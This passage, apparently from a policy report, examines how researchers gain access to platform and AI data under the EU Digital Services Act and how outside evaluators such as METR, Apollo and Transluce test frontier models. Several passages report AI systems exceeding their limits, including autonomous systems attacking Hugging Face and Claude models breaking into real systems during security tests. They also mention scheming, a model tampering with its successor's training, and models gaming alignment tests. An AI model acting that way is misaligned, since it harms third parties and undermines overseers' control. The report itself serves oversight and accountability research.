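The regulators respond that they are learning and cooperating. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, promises in *European Commission adopts Delegated Act on Data Access* that coordinators will assess applications consistently wherever researchers submit them. The coordinators are also writing joint guidance, and in May they met the companies to prepare for the first requests. Some are holding events for researchers, including one that Slovenia's regulator announced for 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*). This should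 produce better applications, but it doesn't give the Irish regulator more staff, and the coordinators could all be too strict.

Leaving the decision with one authority can be justified. Companies would otherwise face different rules in 27 countries, and researchers could choose the most lenient coordinator. An authority that handles most of the requests will also learn faster than one that sees two a year. But researchers have no alternative if that authority is slow or too cautious, and it is based in the country that hosts the companies' European headquarters. There is no evidence that the companies' presence has influenced a decision, and the authority's caution so far could as easily come from fear of losing in court.

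The Commission must evaluate the whole DSA by 17 November 2027, but it could fix some of these problems sooner. The 80-day limit and the application requirements are in its own delegated act, and it runs the portal that can't handle a change of team. The DSA itself requires researchers to belong to a research organisation and gives the final say to the coordinator where the company is based, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to change those rules.

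## When the data-access law reaches AI products: ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier, and from January 2027 researchers will have the same rights to its data as to Google's or Meta's. They had already tried to use Article 40 to study the AI-written summaries in Google's search engine, which the Commission designated years earlier.

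### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

OpenAI triggered the designation by reporting about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that this figure counts users of ChatGPT's web search feature, so it leaves out people who only chat. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* shows that the figure had risen to 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September 2026, or about two in five people in the EU. According to PPC Land, the Commission takes these counts from the companies without vouching for their methods, but OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate a number that brings it extra duties.

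The DSA defines a search engine broadly, as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). An AI-written answer can therefore count as a search result. The Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, says only briefly that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is in X.

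Lawyers still disagree about how well the label fits. The DSA regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store other people's content. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that ChatGPT seems to write most of its output itself. No court had applied the definition to generative AI by February 2026, when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued for the designation. The designation binds OpenAI unless a court annuls it, and Amazon and Zalando failed in earlier challenges to their own designations.

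By January OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the systemic risks that ChatGPT poses, undergo yearly independent audits, and set up an archive of the adverts it recently began showing in ChatGPT in Europe. According to Slaughter and May, it must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to affect them critically. OpenAI will probably have to do this much more often than an older platform, because AI products change so quickly. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide researchers' applications for internal data.

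### Whether the chat function is covered

Most people use ChatGPT to chat, not to search the web, so the designation will be much more useful to researchers if it covers conversations. The press release names ChatGPT as a whole and says the Commission can investigate the service and, "where applicable, any related system", but it doesn't explain what counts as a related system. The Commission had not published the full decision by early September, when The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* called the scope of OpenAI's duties on conversations "guesswork".

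On the narrow reading, the DSA applies when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when she then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told reporters that the law's strongest duties don't cover risks such as emotional dependency on the chatbot. The Commission has covered only part of a service before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

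Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) propose a broader reading in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They work at AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology policy, and had argued for this designation since 2023. They think the chat function could itself be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it isn't, they think assessing search requires looking at how OpenAI designed the underlying model, including its training data.

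That second argument is hard to answer, because a language model writes the answer whether or not ChatGPT has searched the web, and users can move between questions that trigger a search and questions that don't without noticing. But the argument covers the model only where the model affects search. It wouldn't clearly cover a teenager who confides in ChatGPT for hours without triggering a web search. The Commission's list of risks includes minors and mental well-being, but the press release gives the same list for Reddit and Roblox, so it is weak evidence about whether chat is covered.

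### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

AI Overviews, the short answers that Google generates and places above its search results, raise no such doubt about scope because they are part of Google Search. On 30 October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, the nonprofit that gave up its Instagram study in 2021, announced that it was using Article 40(4) to request Google's data on them. This appears to be the first public request about an AI product since the procedure opened. AlgorithmWatch had also asked for data on chatbots in February 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections, but the detailed rules did not exist yet.

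AlgorithmWatch says in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the Overview. It fears that newspapers and other reliable sources will lose the visitors who keep them in business. The DSA lists media pluralism among the fundamental rights that a very large service may put at risk, so the subject fits the law well.

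AlgorithmWatch was also worried about accuracy. Google had said it wouldn't show Overviews on news or politics, but in September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily got them for questions about the German government. Several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. The group joined media organisations in a complaint to the German regulator, and in later tests political Overviews were less common. It couldn't tell whether the complaint had caused the change, because outsiders see only the results on the day they test, not what Google changed or when.

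Google gave the Commission a risk assessment before launching Overviews in the EU, and the Commission was reviewing it, according to MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*. AlgorithmWatch called the details of Google's assessments "mysterious". Oliver Marsh, its head of technology research, said companies keep asking outsiders to trust that they have good data on risks, and that researchers might now see that data themselves.

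The figures AlgorithmWatch describes would not be enough to show how Overviews affect traffic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people click on a website after 60 of every 100 searches without an Overview but only 40 of every 100 with one. Google may show Overviews more often for simple questions, which people would have settled without clicking anyway, so the gap of 20 could mostly reflect the type of question. Now suppose Google had run an A/B test that hid Overviews from a random group of users, and those users clicked after 45 of every 100 searches that would otherwise have shown one. The Overviews would then have reduced clicks by 5 per 100 searches, not 20. An applicant could also request the results of such a test.

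Sources disagree about whether AlgorithmWatch has received data access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that it was "already using" its vetted access to study AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch's own press release describes a request that it had sent to the German regulator to assess. As of May 2026, its press page listed no later news about the request. On 16 September, Katrin Weller said that the coordinators had not approved anyone. AlgorithmWatch's request was therefore either pending or refused.

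Google's EU base is also in Ireland, so the decision is up to the Irish coordinator, whose 80 working days to decide would have ended in late February. AlgorithmWatch has not said whether it has received an answer.

### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

Vermeulen and Lemoine say that Article 40(12) will give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That right may cover little, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, whereas a public Facebook post is open to anyone.

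The public-data right could be more useful for automated testing. In the X case, the Commission decided that a company's terms can't forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. If the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI couldn't use its terms to stop a researcher from sending thousands of election questions to the website and recording the answers. But nobody has settled whether an answer generated on request counts as public data.

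The safest requests for internal data would concern search, which the designation certainly covers. A political scientist studying the listed risk to electoral processes could ask which websites ChatGPT had retrieved and cited when users in one country asked about a national election. She could request daily totals and the dates on which OpenAI changed how it selects sources. She could get some of this by questioning ChatGPT herself, but she wouldn't know what real voters had asked. She would also be too late to follow the next big campaign, for France's presidential election. If she applied on the first working day of January 2027, the 80 working days would end after the first round.

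A media researcher could put AlgorithmWatch's question to OpenAI, asking for data on how often users click on the sources ChatGPT cites, broken down by publisher, and on any tests of different ways to display links. According to a TollBit figure cited by the News Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, and reported by Verfassungsblog, click-through rates from chatbots are 95.7% lower than from traditional search. Publishers have a stake in that number, and OpenAI should have the data to check it.

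A request about minors' mental health would be more valuable but much less certain to succeed. A psychologist could ask how many conversations OpenAI's safety systems had flagged for signs of self-harm, by age group, and what ChatGPT did next. She could also ask whether OpenAI had tested features that made people talk to ChatGPT for longer. A lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, has drawn attention to these risks. If the Commission adopts the narrow reading, OpenAI could argue that such conversations fall outside the designation. Bassini is more optimistic and expects the Commission to be able to require measures that protect users' well-being, perhaps including emergency mechanisms.

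All of these requests are for totals, and applicants would be wise to keep to totals. People tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't post on Facebook, so a request for the conversations themselves would need very strong safeguards. Goanta and Iamnitchi's request for TikTok data, which was arguably less intimate, failed partly because of data security. Applicants will also have to guess what OpenAI stores until it publishes its data catalogue. Weller noted that researchers understand the data structures of search engines much less well than those of social media, and those of chatbots are probably even harder to understand.

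### What the route probably won't provide

Article 40(4) covers only existing data about a designated service, so it excludes most of what someone testing a frontier model wants. A model that OpenAI hasn't released isn't part of ChatGPT, so a researcher has no obvious claim to it. If OpenAI had tried an unfinished model on some European users, she might get the results, but only months later.

She also can't use Article 40(4) to get a version of ChatGPT with its safeguards off, because that is a system to run rather than a record of something that happened. An applicant could argue that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are data, since the DSA doesn't define the term. But OpenAI would object that handing them over would expose its trade secrets and weaken its security. That objection would be very strong, and no regulator is likely to order the handover.

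It is less clear whether the law covers existing tests of dangerous capabilities. Public security is one of the listed risks, so a researcher could ask for the results of tests OpenAI had already run on whether ChatGPT helps people plan cyberattacks. None of the lawyers who have written about the designation suggests this. She would have to show that the risk comes from ChatGPT as people in the EU use it, and OpenAI could again object on security grounds. She would also have to publish her results, which would be a problem if the details could help an attacker. Even if she succeeded, she would be reading OpenAI's tests instead of running her own.

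The EU deals with weapons, loss of control and autonomous hacking mainly through a separate law, the AI Act. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the Act's guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights. The DSA's emphasis is roughly the opposite, so it may work fairly well for studying elections or the news business but poorly for studying whether a model is dangerous.

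Researchers' access under Article 40 also depends on a service's number of EU users, regardless of how capable its model is. A developer with a more dangerous model but too few users would have no obligations to researchers. ChatGPT was the only AI assistant among the 28 designated services at the end of August. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises other companies with large EU audiences and search features to assume they will eventually be designated. That is a prediction, and a developer that sells mainly to businesses might never reach the threshold of 45 million users.

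## The access that evaluators of frontier AI have now

The DSA gives researchers no obvious right to test a model that OpenAI hasn't released, so they need the company's agreement. A few organisations have such agreements with developers, and since August 2026 some evaluators have worked inside the companies. Everyone else tests the public products, under terms of service that forbid much of what a safety test involves.

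### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking ability, laboratory planning and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. But until recently evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does. A misaligned model could do damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

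In Apollo's main example, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development than the version an outsider would normally have tested. In September 2026, as the details alarmed people in the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

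The need to show an outside evaluator a complete set of records had already led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case in August, in transcripts the search had missed, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

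### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic chose METR, and says evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR can then disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether the findings depended on it.

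Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

METR took no payment for its first assessment under high access, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

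*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic published its terms, argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

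The argument about revocation is strong. A bank can't remove its examiners, because they are there by law, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, but they are harder to avoid in a field this small, where the people who know how to test a frontier model have often worked with those who build one. METR at least discloses these ties.

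### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay a report.

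Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the organizations' agreements in detail. The table compares these agreements with METR's access at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing; first assessment took eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
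| What evaluators see | Internal tools and company data | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
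| What evaluators can't publish | Redacted material | Redacted material, and employees' statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms | Redacted material, and any results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

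The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Transluce will study at least one such model, and Apollo's case for embedding is based largely on risks that arise before release. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its users, only the committee would know, not the public. OpenAI can reasonably say it has to protect unreleased products, but it could do that with redactions.

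Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps employees' mistaken statements from being published, but it also lets OpenAI keep true but inconvenient ones out of a report.

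Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

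METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

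Mowshowitz is right on both points. Six weeks with a handful of models is far from employee-like access, but Transluce will see material that outside evaluators have generally not seen. The pilots also expire, so OpenAI can end the arrangement without expelling anyone. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not agreed on the details.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

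An evaluator that wants a developer to give it access again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available evidence on whether METR has done so. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it shows METR more information than it publishes.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It published both its original review and the one it wrote after Anthropic planned corrections, so readers could see the company's original errors.

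The October review was a harder test, because Anthropic had the right to veto it. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

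METR had read an internal version of the report, and some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access therefore made METR more critical, but nobody outside could check its warning. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method but kept its conclusions. The review came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, when METR had a lot to lose.

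METR was candid about Anthropic's evidence, at some risk to itself, but it has been less free elsewhere. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared internal models and information, then approved which non-public details could appear. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had shaped the exercise. A company could withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it, and METR kept some unflattering claims out of the public report. The published findings may still be right, but a reader can't treat silence about a company as good news.

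METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first assessment under high access. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

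Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But a company would also want to hide this information from competitors, so the public can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

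All three reviews criticise Anthropic's reasoning or evidence but accept that the risk was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a review that found the risk too high, or whether METR would get the same access afterwards.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra objects to any reliance on evaluators' private judgment. She argues that an auditor needs settled standards, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same secret evidence, and readers would have no way to choose between them. METR's November report supports her argument, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.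 Some evidence will still have to stay secret, but her argument is a good reason to make developers justify each redaction.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had uncovered this "breach of trust". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

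The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company has chosen, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules and know how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other staff.

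The dispute affects evaluators whoever is right. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and OpenAI employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about contact with METR will probably be careful about talking to evaluators. The rules that OpenAI published five weeks later could help a little, because approved employees now know that they may talk to an assessor. An employee without approval who thinks her manager has hidden something would have to let the company know before she could explain it to Apollo.

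### Everyone else: terms of service and the 2024 letter

Most people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to bypass safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids it without the company's permission. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison when the request is disguised as fiction, a researcher has to do what these terms prohibit. Automated systems that look for abuse can't easily distinguish her from someone who intends to poison people, and the company may close her account.

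Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen in the winter of 2023–24 after he showed that its image generator would produce near-copies of film stills.

In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, published an open letter asking AI developers for a safe harbour. More than 350 people eventually signed it, including academics, journalists and lawyers. They warned AI companies not to repeat what social media platforms had done to researchers, and asked for two kinds of protection:

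- a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting flaws;
- a technical safe harbour, in which companies would not close such people's accounts, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualified.

The technical half of the letter's proposal covers account bans, which the Knight Institute's draft law for social media research did not. It is also more demanding, because a company would have to let people approved by an outside reviewer extract dangerous answers. The usual objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. The letter relies on independent reviewers to prevent this, and a company could also monitor approved accounts closely without closing them.

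Developers have mostly responded with bug bounties, which pay people for reporting particular flaws. OpenAI invites good-faith security researchers to report vulnerabilities and pays for some of the reports. In 2026 it added a bounty for safety problems, such as outsiders hijacking its agents, but excluded ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse. In 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of dangerous questions.

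These programmes are useful and give some researchers clear permission, but the company decides which flaws count. They offer little to someone who wants to test whether a model gives worse medical advice to poorer patients, or to someone who wants to publish before the company has agreed that there is a problem. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Any developer can adopt it, but it protects researchers only from the developers that do.

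Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could test generative AI for bias and similar problems. The office refused in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not have changed.

### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, which here means large-scale harm from the models themselves. The developers may do all the testing with their own staff.

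Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and require the developer to give access to the model through an API or by other means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

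An expert the Commission appoints would have a stronger position than METR, because the developer couldn't withdraw her access. But only the Commission can start the process. The Act has no equivalent of Article 40(4) of the DSA, which lets a researcher start it herself.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, goes further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

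After release, signatories must also give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must protect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. A signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days.

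This is the closest thing to the safe harbour that Longpre's group requested, since a ban on technical retaliation presumably rules out closing an evaluator's account. But it protects only the evaluators a company has accepted, and a graduate student with an ordinary subscription is not clearly one of them. The company also judges the applications, as X did when it rejected many researchers who asked for public data.

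The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026 to make the term more precise:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box (prompts only) | Minimal |
| 2 | Grey-box (some internals) | Substantial |
| 3 | White-box (all internals) | Comprehensive |

They think these levels correspond to the different standards of access in the Code. An evaluator could say "we had level 1 access for a week", and a reader would know how much weight to give a finding that a model wasn't dangerous. Real arrangements don't always fit one level. Transluce seems to have little more than black-box access to OpenAI's models, but it will read internal tests and safety documents that go well beyond minimal information. Transluce will describe its conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's separate standard,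 which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators.

### US state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outsiders were involved in assessing it. A developer can comply by reporting truthfully that no outsider was involved. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows SB 53.

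SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI's dismissed researchers would therefore have trouble relying on it for their contact with METR, even if what they discussed was serious enough to qualify.

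Neither the AI Act nor these state laws give an outside evaluator a right to test a frontier model. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could complain publicly but couldn't force Anthropic to restore it. Under the Code, Anthropic would still need outside evaluators for its riskiest new models, but it could choose someone other than METR.

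## Where the comparison holds, where it fails, and what access rules for AI could copy

Scott, Stockmann and colleagues (2025), in *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability*, suggest that rules on social media data could become a benchmark for researchers who study AI. Whether they should depends on how similar the positions of social media researchers and AI researchers are. The table compares the main cases on six questions. Its last row covers someone who tests a public AI model through an ordinary account, without any agreement.

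| Case | Who chooses the researcher | Who sets the question | Who holds the data or model | Who can delay or edit publication | Who can end access, and on what notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2020 election study | Two lead academics | Academics and Meta | Meta | Meta could ask for removal of confidential or personal information | Meta; it let the study finish | Public criticism |
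| NYU Ad Observatory | Nobody; the team started it | The team | NYU held volunteers' copies | Nobody | Facebook; ban came nine months after a warning letter | None that restored access |
| Twitter's academic API | Twitter | Researchers | Twitter, with copies held by researchers | Nobody | Twitter; one week, later extended | None |
| CrowdTangle | Meta | Users | Meta, with downloads | Nobody | Meta; five months | EU proceedings, which did not stop the closure |
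| Public data, Article 40(12) | The company | Researchers, within EU systemic risks | The company, with copies held by researchers | Nobody, under the DSA | The company; no fixed notice | Complaint to a regulator; in Germany, a court order |
| Internal data, Article 40(4) | National coordinator | Researchers, within EU systemic risks | The company or a clean room | Coordinator, through confidentiality terms | Coordinator, after hearing the researchers | Courts, probably Irish |
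| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, often starting from Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic; no known notice period | Public complaint |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Both, in an agreed scope | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact and ask for delay | OpenAI; Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, Apollo's four months | Transluce can go to a board committee |
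| Ordinary AI account | Nobody | The researcher | The developer | Nobody | The developer; can be immediate | No right to return |

Researchers who used Twitter's data or CrowdTangle had more freedom than METR has at Anthropic. They chose their own questions and published without asking the company. They still lost their access, because a company can withdraw access without interfering with the findings.

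The AI agreements look most like Meta's 2020 election study. In both, the company admits a small group, keeps the records and can have confidential material removed before publication. The newer terms are better in one respect, because METR and Transluce can tell readers when the company has withheld something. In the Meta project, outsiders learned about refusals mainly from Michael Wagner, the independent observer.

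Twitter's new prices and the end of CrowdTangle probably did the most damage to research, and neither was aimed at a particular researcher. A ban on retaliation wouldn't have prevented either. An AI developer could likewise end its evaluation programme to cut costs, without any grudge against the evaluators. Rules that only protect evaluators from punishment wouldn't prevent this, so a law would also have to require developers to provide access.

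Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, see a different pattern, in which platforms restrict researchers as their own reliance on AI grows. They pair eight launches of AI features with restrictions that came at about the same time or within six months. This is weak evidence, because large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall near one. Two of the eight restrictions, Twitter's academic API in 2021 and TikTok's research API in 2023, also gave researchers access they hadn't had before.

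### Retaliation and self-restraint

X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate is the best-documented case of retaliation, because a judge found that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. X has appealed. The evidence of retaliation is more ambiguous for the NYU ban, which Facebook had threatened for months, and for the closure of CrowdTangle, which Meta shut down only after building a replacement.

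The AI company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would reproduce film stills. OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed disagree about why it dismissed them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have ended an evaluator's access over what the evaluator found. That is mildly reassuring, but their closest arrangements with evaluators began only in the second half of 2026, and METR has accepted in all its reviews of Anthropic that the risk was low.

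Self-restraint is much harder to observe. AlgorithmWatch announced that it had closed its Instagram project under pressure, but a doctoral student who picks a safer topic doesn't publicize the choice. In the survey conducted after Twitter closed its API, most respondents worried about legal action, but that doesn't show that they changed their research, and nobody knows what they would have studied otherwise.

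Limited access can also skew research without making anyone afraid. Persily and Tucker (2020), in *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research*, warned that the data platforms release could bias the research agenda and its findings. Most of the studies their book covered used Twitter data, though scholars did not agree that Twitter was the most important platform for politics. AI researchers who have only the public API will likewise study what prompts reveal, such as refusals and biased answers. A large literature on refusals could then make them look more important than a developer's internal use of its models, which outsiders rarely see.

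METR may have been candid in its reviews, but it may also have held back somewhat. Readers can compare the two versions of its May review, but they can't see which questions METR decided not to ask. Evaluators could publish their questions before access begins, as Meta's academic partners registered their plans, and then list what the company refused. This would show which questions were dropped along the way, though not those an evaluator was too cautious to write down.

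### Four objections to the comparison

The comparison with platforms is weak for questions about how a released model answers, because AI researchers have much better access. Anyone can buy API access to most frontier models, whereas no platform sells the use of its feed algorithm. A graduate student can send a model ten thousand questions, change one word in each and send them again. Social media researchers could vary the real algorithm only in a joint study like Meta's.

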